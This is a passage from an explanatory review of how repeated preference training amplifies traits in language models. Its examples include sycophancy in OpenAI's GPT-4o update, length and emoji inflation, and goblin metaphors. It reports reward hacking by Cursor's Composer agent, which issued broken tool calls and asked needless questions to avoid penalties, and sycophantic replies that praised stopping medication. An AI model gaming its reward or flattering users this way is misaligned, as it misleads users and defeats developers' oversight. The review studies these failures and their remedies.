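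Sampling noise alone would also raise a trait about as often as it lowered it, but Roe and colleagues saw more fading than growth. They suggest that each imitation loses some of the trait. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) compares self-training to experiments in which each person learns a language from the previous learner, so that whatever learners find natural gradually takes over. In that account, a model's built-in leanings, such as a preference for frequent and simple forms, grow over the generations. Training on 50,000 passages per generation slowed the growth but did not stop it.

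The two results are compatible if the outcome depends on whether the trait suits the model. Mystical bliss is foreign to an ordinary chatbot, so the model's existing habits may weaken it. Pretrained models already tend to agree with users, so copying could preserve or strengthen that tendency better than it preserved most of the planted traits, but these experiments did not test that.

### When the newest model always wins

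The third method was DPO. In every cycle after planting, the latest model wrote all the winning answers and the initial model wrote all the losing ones. Roe and colleagues tested four traits this way on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, using 40 to 160 pairs per cycle.

When each cycle continued from the previous one, bliss grew strongly, belief in luck grew under most settings, and misanthropy grew moderately. Misalignment barely rose. Some runs reached the extreme end of the scale. Growth still occurred after changes to the training settings that would have removed it in the copying experiments, and when the losing answers came from the model of two cycles earlier instead of the initial one.

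Restarting from the initial model in each cycle mostly prevented the trait from growing. The one exception used a constant learning rate and many more pairs per cycle, and there the trait stopped rising after the second cycle.

Continuing from the previous model is not enough by itself to cause growth. Roe and colleagues also ran the document experiment without restarts and found no amplification. For hopelessness, copying answers produced much the same mixture of growth and collapse with or without restarts. The contrast between winners and losers seems to drive the trait in one direction.

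A short calculation shows why restarts matter so much here. As in delta learning, one model writes every winner and another every loser, so the labels imply a reward even though nobody judged the answers. The reward gap in favour of the trait is x, the amount by which the latest model's log-odds of showing it exceed the initial model's. Suppose that one cycle of training adds k times this gap to the log-odds of the model it starts from. Then

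continual training: next x = (1 + k) × x

restarted training: next x = k × x

Continual training amplifies the trait for any k above zero, while restarted training does so only if k is above 1. With k = 0.5, an initial model that shows the trait 20% of the time and a planting step that raises this to 29%, the results are:

| Cycles after planting | Continual | Restarted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 29% |
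| 1 | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | 57% | 21% |
| 5 | 92% | 20% |

If every cycle reached its exact optimum, k would equal the optimisation pressure β. The penalties that Roe and colleagues tried correspond to a β between 2.5 and 40, so the idealised formula predicts growth even with restarts. Growth mostly did not occur, which suggests that one pass over so few pairs left the model far short of the optimum. Restarts may therefore not always prevent growth when developers train for longer.

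The restarted runs also used the initial model as the reference policy, whereas the continual runs used the previous cycle's model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the starting weights from that of the reference policy. In the idealised formula, only the reference policy matters, but in a short training run the starting weights matter too.

The trait grows continually in this calculation, and faster than under the growth law with a fixed reward gap. The gap widens as the trait spreads, because the newest model wins however extreme it has become. Roe and colleagues chose this rule as a simplified model of users who come to prefer whatever their latest chatbot does. No person or automated judge compared the answers.

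The DPO result is good evidence that continual DPO turns a persistent preference into a growing trait. Its main limit is that it is no evidence that people have such a preference. People who liked a little mysticism might well reject a model that offered nothing else. Roe and colleagues also did not test sycophancy with DPO. They consider it a natural candidate for growth because users may consistently prefer agreement, but they base that argument on other research.

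### The cost in coherence

Traits that grew usually damaged the model's writing. In one copying run, the score for belief in luck rose nearly to the maximum while the answers turned into strings of lucky emojis. Models with the hopelessness trait repeated apologies or echoed the question. In the document experiments, the misaligned model produced short, repetitive insults.

Continual DPO did less damage, and GPT-4o-mini still rated most answers as coherent. By the fourth cycle, however, sentences had become much shorter, and the blissful model comforted users in fragments of a few words. Roe and colleagues also estimated how many plausible next words the model was choosing among. This number first rose along with the belief in luck, so the model was not just repeating one stock answer. It fell sharply in the three runs where coherence collapsed.

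Roe and colleagues call the loss of coherence a natural shield against extreme traits. It protects least against sycophancy. In the copying runs where sycophancy grew, the answers settled into a repetitive pattern of praise ("You're not just X, you're Y") but remained fluent. They described stopping medication or maxing out credit cards as brave, and never advised against it. A developer who checked only for garbled text would probably miss the sycophancy.

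The set-up may also partly explain the loss of coherence. The newest answers won even when they consisted of emojis, whereas real judges would reject such answers. Rejecting them could stop the trait from growing further, or could remove the garbled versions and leave a more readable form of the same trait.

### A judge that is right by definition

Experiments by Wolf and colleagues seem to show the opposite, because repeated rounds improved the models. The team studied overoptimisation, in which a policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while the judges' opinion of it stagnates or falls.

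Their policy had 410 million parameters, and most of their reward models had 70 million. In each of four rounds, the large model that stood in for human judges compared answers the current policy had given to 1,000 instructions. The researchers then trained a new reward model on these comparisons and optimised the policy against it. The penalty was tiny, equivalent to β = 10,000, so a flawed reward model could do a lot of harm. They ran nearly every variant eight times.

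Overoptimisation shrank as the rounds went on, and the gains levelled off after about three. The size of the benefit depended on what each round inherited from earlier ones:

- Reward models trained on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. Using only the latest comparisons, or a sample of fixed size, helped less.
- Combining the reward models from several rounds added little when they were small. It helped more when they had 160 million parameters.
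- Restarting the policy from the SFT model in every round was the most robust choice.
- Continuing from the previous round's policy was the least successful. On average, the judge's score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.
- Blending the last policy with its own starting point gave steady improvement, but could not rescue the runs that had gone most wrong.

A better reward model did not repair the continued policy because long optimisation had left too little variety in its answers for training to select from.

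Both studies therefore found restarts safer. They disagree only about whether repetition helps, because they repeated different things. Wolf and colleagues used a judge that was right by definition, so every mistake in training was a reward-model error, which fresh comparisons could reduce. Roe and colleagues used no separate reward model and imposed a preference for the newest answers, so later rounds followed a fixed bias and had no reward-model error to correct.

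In a real pipeline, both kinds of error may be present. Suppose that judges favour agreement with mistaken users by 0.5, and that the first reward model exaggerates this by another 1.0. Fresh comparisons halve the exaggeration in each round, but leave the judges' own 0.5 untouched. For a model that starts at 20% agreement, with β = 1, the results are:

| Round | Reward gap | Agreement, restarted | Agreement, continual with a moving reference |
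|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 53% | 53% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 40% | 75% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 35% | 87% |
| 4 | 0.625 | 32% | 92% |

With restarts, each version agrees less than the last, but agreement settles at 29% rather than 20% because the judges' bias remains. A developer who sees the decline might wrongly conclude that repetition is solving the problem. With continual training, agreement keeps rising even though the reward model improves every round.

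### Answers that get longer every round

Answer length is the clearest measured example of a stylistic trait that grows over rounds, partly because counting characters requires no judge. The best-known examples come from iterative DPO, in which the latest model writes pairs of answers, a judge picks the better answer in each pair, and the model trains on those choices before writing the next batch.

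In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta had Llama 2 70B score its own answers out of five for qualities such as relevance and coverage, then trained it to prefer the highest-scoring answer over the lowest. Over two rounds of DPO, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. Its answers also became more than twice as long, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge may have contributed to the wins.

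*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) shows the most extreme growth. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a separate, larger reward model as the judge. Each round started from the previous round's model and used it as the reference, as the growth law assumes. By the third round, the average answer was about 5,600 characters long, nearly three times the length of GPT-4's answers, and much of the text was repetitive.

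The researchers measured quality with a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for an automated judge's bias toward long answers. By this measure, the model beat GPT-4 17.7% of the time before any of the training and only 12% of the time after the third round. (A table in the same paper gives 45.5% for training without a length penalty but doesn't specify the round, so the figure may come from an earlier one.) The uncorrected win rate was far higher than 12%, so a developer who relied on it would have thought the training had worked.

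Liu and colleagues then added a length penalty from the second round onwards. It gives a longer winner less credit, as if part of its win were due to length. At the strength they used, 0.02 per token (a word or word fragment), training favours an answer 100 tokens longer than its rival only if the longer answer wins more than 88% of the time.

The answers then stayed close to 2,000 characters, and the length-controlled win rate rose from 29.4% after the first round to 42.1% and then 50.5%. Most of the extra length had evidently not improved quality.

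*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) found slower growth over four rounds with a different 7-billion-parameter model. It compared using a separate reward model as the judge with using the policy's own preferences.

| Training | Length at start | Length afterwards (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, self-judged | 1,092 | 1,552, then 2,552 |
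| Liu and colleagues, no penalty | 1,376 | about 5,600 after three rounds |
| Liu and colleagues, with penalty | 1,376 | 2,058, then 1,938, then 2,045 |
| Kim and colleagues, separate reward model | 1,409 | 1,709 after four rounds |
| Kim and colleagues, self-judged | 1,409 | 2,412 after four rounds |

The covariance formula predicts that every round adds the same amount of length if judges value each extra character equally and the spread of lengths stays constant. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the first round of DPO added 460 characters and the second added 1,000. The second round also used more pairs (6,942, against 3,964 in the first), so it had more opportunity to change the model. Two rounds are too few to test the formula, but they show no sign of growth slowing. Length also has more room to grow than agreement, which can't exceed 100%.

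A length penalty needs the right strength. Kim and colleagues tried two kinds, which reduced the final length only from 1,709 characters to 1,689 and 1,613. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that without a penalty, the winning answers in their first round of training pairs were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones, and they adjusted the penalty until this difference almost disappeared. After one round, the model's length-controlled win rate was 18.9%, compared with 13.3% without the penalty. Doubling the penalty shortened the answers to 876 characters and reduced the win rate to 14.4%.

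Chen and colleagues also mixed the new pairs with an equal number of old ones from the model's original preference data. This improved the win rate but did not shorten the answers. Without the penalty, they averaged 2,600 characters with the mix and 2,570 with only new pairs. In the loop where models imitate users' picks, making reference data half of the training mix strongly limits growth, because the model also imitates the reference answers. The winners and losers in the old preference pairs, however, were about equally long, so training on them did little to make the model write less.

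Formatting follows a similar pattern. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) compared iterative DPO with a single pass over a fixed dataset, using the same number of reward-model judgements for each. After one round on 20,000 pairs, the iterative model already favoured features such as lists and bold text about as strongly as the other model did after 60,000. Later rounds increased the bias further, because training on each new batch of answers could reinforce whatever the reward model overrated in it. In examples from *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), DPO with an ordinary reward model still produced longer answers with more bold text and more paragraphs.

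These results support the prediction that a rewarded style accumulates when each round builds on the last. They are weaker evidence about human feedback, because reward models and language models did the judging. Chatbot Arena votes show that people often prefer longer answers too, but an automated judge may favour length more strongly than people do. Length is also easy to penalise because a program can measure it exactly, whereas penalising unwarranted agreement requires first working out which agreements are unwarranted.

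### What happens to accuracy

Few studies report accuracy round by round, and those from 2025 and 2026 offer especially little evidence. No one seems to have published an experiment that trained a model on real people's feedback over several rounds and counted how often it agreed with users' mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not test their theory of sycophancy over repeated rounds.

Some studies of iterative DPO do include standard tests. In the table, Natural Questions tests factual recall, MMLU tests knowledge of many academic subjects, TruthfulQA tests resistance to common misconceptions, and GSM8K tests school mathematics. The last row comes from *IRIS* (2026), a method that aims to reduce false descriptions by having a model rank its own answers to questions about images.

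| Study and test | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, Natural Questions | 35.5 | 33.1 | 31.9 | – |
| Yuan and colleagues, MMLU | 69.3 | 69.3 | 69.4 | – |
| Liu and colleagues, TruthfulQA | 52.5 | 55.1 | 57.9 | 57.6 |
| Liu and colleagues, GSM8K | 72.0 | 73.7 | 66.4 | 65.8 |
| *IRIS*, LLaVA-Bench | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.9 | 61.8 |

Three of the five accuracy scores ended 3 to 6 points lower, though accuracy did not collapse in any of these experiments. The model trained by Yuan and colleagues lost 3.6 points on factual questions while its win rate doubled. Liu and colleagues' figures are for the version with the length penalty, so controlling length did not prevent the fall in mathematics.

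These falls don't show that the judges preferred wrong answers, because the model may have lost skills that its training didn't exercise. Yuan and colleagues point out that their training prompts had little to do with the tests. The score on TruthfulQA rose, so repeated preference training can make a model more truthful in one respect while it gets worse in another.

Kim and colleagues come closest to tracking honesty. After each round, they checked whether the model's implicit preferences favoured the answer that people had labelled as more honest. The two ordinary methods became notably less accurate over the rounds. Kim and colleagues' own method sorts prompts by the qualities they call for, such as conciseness or a particular tone, and instructs the model accordingly, so that the mixture of qualities stays the same as in the original preference data. With this method, accuracy on honesty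 rose from 63% to 81%. The test measures which of two existing answers a model ranks higher, so it doesn't show whether the model's own answers are true.

A fall in one round can be temporary, so results from a single round may mislead. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) follows one question about gremolata, an Italian condiment, through three rounds. The initial model wrongly said it came from the Veneto region. After one round the model repeated the mistake and added the city of Padua, after two it no longer named a region, and after three it correctly named Milan and Lombardy. This is one example chosen for publication, so it can't show how often this happens.

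Accuracy improves more dependably when the reward measures it. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes training a model to reconstruct text from another model's internal activity, with more faithful reconstructions preferred. Over up to six rounds of continual DPO, the reconstructions captured more of the gist and detail of the original text, with the largest gains in the first few rounds. But the model also repeated itself more as the rounds went on.

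## What has happened in deployed products?

Companies train models on real people's reactions over many rounds as part of their business, which researchers have rarely done. The companies' accounts cover far more users than the experiments do, but they are less complete because companies tend to publish after fixing a problem and to give their own explanation instead of the underlying figures.

### Thumbs as a reward at OpenAI

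On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI moved ChatGPT's users to a new version of GPT-4o, which it began withdrawing three days later. OpenAI wrote afterwards that the model had not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

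This can happen even if no single change would have made the model sycophantic. Let Δ be the reward for agreeing with a mistaken user minus the reward for correcting them. Suppose Δ was −0.20 under the old mix of rewards, and two changes each raise it by 0.15. With either change alone, Δ is −0.05 and training still favours correction. With both, Δ is +0.10 and training favours agreement. Testing the changes one at a time would not reveal the problem.

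OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Its post gives neither the signals' weights nor a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs data. That data probably mattered, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

### Choosing among whole models

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe how OpenAI chose the GPT-4o update. They interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for The New York Times. Engineers built many versions of the model with slightly different recipes, and OpenAI A/B tested the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety with some of its users. Users preferred the answers of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

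An A/B test like this adds a second level of selection. Training selects among answers, while the test selects among finished models, much as best-of-N selection picks one answer from several. Suppose five candidates differ in how often they agree with mistaken users, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and this rate has a correlation of 0.5 with the test result. The best of five normally distributed results is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The winner therefore agrees more often than the average candidate by

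1.16 × 0.5 × 5 = 2.9 percentage points

If each release's candidates vary around the previous winner, five releases add nearly 15 points, even if no model trains on users' reactions. OpenAI starts each update from a pretrained base model, so the trait would have to carry over through the training recipe.

The A/B test was also a poor check on the new reward. OpenAI's tests count thumbs, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a flattering model scores higher in both training and the test. None of the other evaluations OpenAI required for release measured sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

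The only check that went against HH was a "vibe check" by the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, who thought HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. OpenAI released it anyway because users in the A/B test had liked it. Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, although some felt the model was slightly off. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI had a specific warning about sycophancy and gave the A/B test more weight.

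### A rollback to a flattering version

Complaints began immediately. One user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback the next day.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. This fits the finding by Kirk and colleagues that ratings of single conversations overstate long-term approval. But this focus does not fully explain the backlash, because the complaints arrived within two days, before most people could have tired of the model. Perhaps most users preferred HH and a minority disliked it intensely. An A/B test that counts preferences would not measure that intensity.

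OpenAI described the restored version, which it had released in late March, as more balanced. It kept that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count the March version among them. Agreeableness may have built up over at least two of the five major updates OpenAI had made by then, and the rollback would have undone only the last. The evidence for this is an executive's impression rather than a measurement.

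Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that bad behaviour could now block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. The software developer Willison (2025) had found OpenAI's first statement thin but compared the fuller second one to a good report on a service outage.

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in place of GPT-4o. GPT-5 was less validating, and some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The company had changed one reward but still had reasons to favour a model that people return to. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed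 OpenAI for records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

### Goblins

OpenAI's next well-documented problem was harmless but lasted through several generations of models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that its models filled their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures, starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025.

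After users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" in a few answers asked colleagues to include it in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" 52%, which did not seem alarming. The rise was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis linked it to "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could select. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

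The developers then compared answers that used creature words with answers to the same training task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality scored the answers with creature words higher. Because this comparison holds the task constant, it comes close to measuring a reward gap for a single habit. But it doesn't show how large the gap was, or whether the creature words themselves or the playful writing around them raised the score.

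OpenAI gave this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without them. One would expect equal proportions if training added the same amount to the log-odds of a rare habit in every context. For example, adding 1.6 raises a 1% habit to about 5% and a 0.01% habit to about 0.05%. The second increase is proportionally as large but much harder to notice.

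The spread was less even in the released products. According to PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*, mentions of goblins rose by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality, 737% under Quirky and 265% under Friendly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They fell under Efficient and Professional, perhaps because the instructions for those personalities discouraged whimsy.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins became rarer. GPT-5.5 never had that personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning examples and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, then, on further investigation, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. According to OpenAI, earlier models wrote some of these examples and passed on the habit.

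This is a plausible case of a trait that persists in data after its original setting has gone. But GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the old reward may still have been in use as well. The published figures don't show whether the trait came from the data, the reward or both. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. It also added an instruction for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

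The goblins are better evidence of how a rewarded habit spreads than of what people accept, since OpenAI doesn't attribute the reward to users' reactions. They also suggest that a less conspicuous habit could last a long time, because OpenAI took about four months to trace one that any program can detect by counting a word. Replies that wrongly agree with a flu patient can't be detected that way.

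### Hearts at Meta

Researchers at Meta directly tested the effect of a weaker reward, which OpenAI's accounts don't cover. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the company's chatbot on "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to a message. Only about one message in 1,000 receives a heart, but the researchers chose hearts because they were better than thumbs-up clicks at predicting whether a new user would still be active in the second week.

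The researchers trained a reward model to estimate the chance that a reply would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average estimate correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests. Reward-model error was therefore small, at least for chatbots that had not trained on this reward. The correlation does not measure judge bias, and they found that the reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones.

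They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts, compared with the first version | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in offline tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
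| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 18.7%.

Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because a reward has no natural zero. The difference of 0.25 between the first and last versions is easier to interpret. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reply that scores 0.25 lower wins about 44% of comparisons, so heavy weighting reduced helpfulness moderately.

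The goodbyes arose because people often leave a heart as they end a conversation. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had typed "ok" or gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the first version.

The extra goodbyes can't explain the gain in hearts. They appeared in about 2% more of the replies, and if those replies were twice as likely as usual to get a heart, the total would rise by only about 2%. Most of the gain probably came from the warmer, more cheerful tone, which was the most visible change. So a habit can become four times as common while contributing very little to the result developers wanted.

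The experiment covered one round of training, and Meta did not retrain the models on the new hearts. The researchers discovered the goodbyes by reading conversations, and found that putting less weight on hearts limited them. They considered the middle version a healthy balance, although its goodbyes had nearly tripled. They warned against using the heart model without separate checks on helpfulness, factuality, instruction following and safety, because on its own it would mainly reward a positive tone.

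### Fifteen generations of chat characters

Another Meta project ran for many more rounds. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. Each generation started again from Llama 3.1, with new data from users and annotators.

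After the public launch in July 2024, the team tested each new generation on users for a week. Seven of the eight raised engagement, by up to 19.4% per active user. A week is too short to show whether people tire of a style, as they did over four weeks in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

Version 12 was the exception, with engagement per active user falling by 2.9%. Yet on user prompts, the reward model scored its replies higher than its predecessor's in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual win rate of 50 to 65%. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model overrated. Version 12 also used many more emojis. The team then aimed to keep these win rates below 65% and changed its data and its instructions to annotators. Later versions raised engagement again and used fewer emojis.

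Nie and colleagues are generous in calling this process self-correcting, since staff had to notice problems and intervene, which they could do only for traits they measured. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60% over the 15 generations, and the team counts this as an improvement. Without a measure of sycophancy, nobody can tell how much of the added positivity was unwarranted.

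There is little evidence about accuracy either. Version 7, the last before launch, scored 79.5% on the MMLU knowledge test, against 83.6% for Meta's standard model of the same size, and 50.5% against 68.0% on a test of harder mathematics. Most scores had been fairly stable from version 2 onwards, so the losses look more like a one-off effect of specialising than accuracy drift. The restarts and the general training data that the team mixed in each time may have helped keep scores stable. The paper gives no such scores for the eight versions after launch.

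In a separate experiment, the team removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues believe the model was copying and amplifying the style of earlier messages in each conversation. The replies with emojis may also have used enthusiastic wording that the reward model scored highly.

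The team also experimented with users' thumbs-up clicks but decided not to use them as a direct reward. People rarely clicked on an early clarifying question but did click on the final answer, so the clicks favoured long answers over questions. People also tended to click at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries and flattery are common. The team used the clicks only to help rank candidate replies for supervised fine-tuning.

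### When showing nothing scores best

A code editor can respond by doing nothing, which chatbots rarely can. Cursor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can press Tab to accept. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how they trained the model to make no suggestion when one would probably be unwelcome.

In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

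0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore earns a positive reward on average only if programmers would accept it more than 25% of the time. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on edits elsewhere in the code. GitHub's Copilot had used a separate filter to decide which suggestions to show. According to a 2022 analysis that Jackson and colleagues cite, the filter hid suggestions that scored below 15%.

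Cursor's Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the reactions for the next training step, so it could run 12 to 16 rounds a day. In September 2025, Cursor announced that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

If programmers' activity stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. Programmers got about as many useful suggestions as before and far fewer useless ones. Showing no suggestion was often the option that met least resistance, and it seems to have served users well.

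The same reward would also suppress valuable suggestions that people usually ignore. Suppose programmers accept only one in five suggestions to add a missing safety check. Each suggestion then gets an average reward of −0.05, so the model gets more reward by showing nothing, even if the four ignored checks would also have prevented a fault.

### An agent that avoids being judged

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, edits files and runs commands itself. Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle that can release an improved version every five hours. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

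However, Composer learned two ways to avoid a bad score. It has to issue a tool call in a valid format to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded every training example with an invalid call, so failures on those examples didn't count. Composer then began to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose an attempt at a hard task earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails, and it fails 80% of the time. The average reward is −0.6, so training makes attempts less likely. The probability they lose must go to other actions, including broken calls, even though those earn no reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. In this example, a broken call would then earn −1, less than the average for an attempt.

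Composer's other way to avoid penalties was to ask questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Some questions are useful, but because of a quirk in the reward, asking never became the worse option, and the agent made fewer and fewer edits. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. At Meta, training on hearts had the opposite effect and roughly halved the number of follow-up questions. Whether asking a question meets the least resistance depends on what the developer records.

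Frequent releases leave little time to notice such habits. A release every five hours means 144 rounds in a month. If each round builds on the last and adds 0.02 to the log-odds of a habit, then under the growth law the habit rises from 5% to 48% of the relevant cases by the end of the month.

Jackson and colleagues reply that real users also make cheating harder to hide. A model that exploits a flaw in a simulated environment gets a higher score, but real users are trying to get work done and are less forgiving, so each exploit in effect becomes a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

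That condition is the point in dispute, and both exploits arose because the reward did not meet it. Also, monitoring revealed the needless questions, not user complaints. The reply is still fairly persuasive for programming, where people often find out quickly that code doesn't work. It applies less well to medical advice, because a flu patient who takes useless antibiotics and recovers anyway has no obvious reason to complain.

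Cursor expects agents to work alone for longer, with users judging a finished result every few hours or less often. Agents should find it harder to avoid these judgements by asking a question or making a broken tool call, but there will be fewer of them.

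## What keeps repeated training from eroding accuracy?

OpenAI, Meta and Cursor mostly corrected their rewards after staff or users had noticed a bad habit. To prevent one, a developer has to change a term in the growth law, under which t rounds with a moving reference add t × β × Δ to the log-odds of agreeing with a mistaken user. Lowering β slows all learning, good and bad, so most remedies change the reward gap Δ instead. Others limit how much the effect accumulates over rounds.

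### The smallest penalty that works

A developer can subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every reply that agrees with a user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues calculate how large λ must be to stop a round of training from making such replies more common, while otherwise changing the trained policy as little as possible.

The answer follows from the formula for a trait that a reply either has or lacks. Let m₁ be the average weight, exp(β × reward), of the agreeing replies before training, and m₀ the average weight of the rest. Agreement rises if m₁ is larger than m₀. Subtracting λ from the reward multiplies the weight of every agreeing reply by exp(−βλ), so agreement stays level when

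exp(−βλ) × m₁ = m₀

and therefore

λ = (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀)

If m₁ is no larger than m₀, training would not raise agreement, so the penalty is zero. This is Theorem 6, which also states that no other policy that keeps agreement from rising is closer than the penalised one, in KL divergence, to the policy that ordinary training would produce. The penalty reduces the probability of every agreeing reply by the same proportion, so it doesn't change the relative probabilities among agreeing replies or among the others. If the judges preferred clear replies to muddled ones, the penalised model still favours clear ones.

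In the running example, with Δ = 0.5 and β = 1, the ratio m₁/m₀ is exp(0.5), so the penalty is 0.5, the same as Δ. If the model agreed with mistaken users 20% of the time, that rate stays at 20% instead of rising to 29%.

The required penalty equals Δ only when all replies in a group earn the same reward. In the earlier case of nine ordinary agreeing replies and a dangerous tenth, Δ was slightly negative, but the required penalty at β = 1 is log(1.35), or 0.30.

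For the flu patient, whose chatbot started with 50% corrections, 45% hedges and 5% agreement, the penalty is 0.79. It keeps agreement at 5%, but hedging still rises to 54% and corrections fall to 41%, only slightly above the 38% without a penalty. Hedging grows because the theorem protects only against agreement, and the judges prefer a vague answer to a frank one.

Small errors in the penalty also accumulate. If the developer subtracts 0.4 instead of 0.5, a gap of 0.1 remains. Agreement then settles at 22% with a fixed reference but reaches 40% after ten rounds with a moving one.

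Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, and the penalties might not suit new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also propose a single penalty for all prompts on which the user is wrong, just large enough to keep average agreement from rising. But average agreement can fall while agreement rises on some prompts. In the earlier example with Δ = +0.5 on 35% of prompts and −0.5 on the rest, the first round slightly lowers average agreement, so the penalty is zero, even though the model now agrees with the user's error more often on that 35%.

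### Flattery about poems

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tried a penalty of this kind. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise sycophantic answers from a reward model's internal activity. They then subtracted a multiple of the probe's score from the reward. The multiple made the penalty vary three quarters as much as the reward among comments on the same poem.

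For the test, Papadatos and Freedman had a language model comment on 300 poems, using best-of-N selection with N up to 32. The user claimed to like the poem in some prompts and to dislike it in others, and GPT-4 judged how far this changed the tone of the comments. As N grew, the comments followed the user's taste more closely under the ordinary reward and less closely under the corrected reward.

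This is good evidence that a penalty can reverse the direction of selection, but it concerns tone rather than factual error, and no model was trained on the corrected reward. Papadatos and Freedman also left for later the question of what the penalty might make worse. Shapira and colleagues, who have not tested their own correction, consider that question more important than whether a penalty works, since punishing a detectable behaviour will obviously reduce it.

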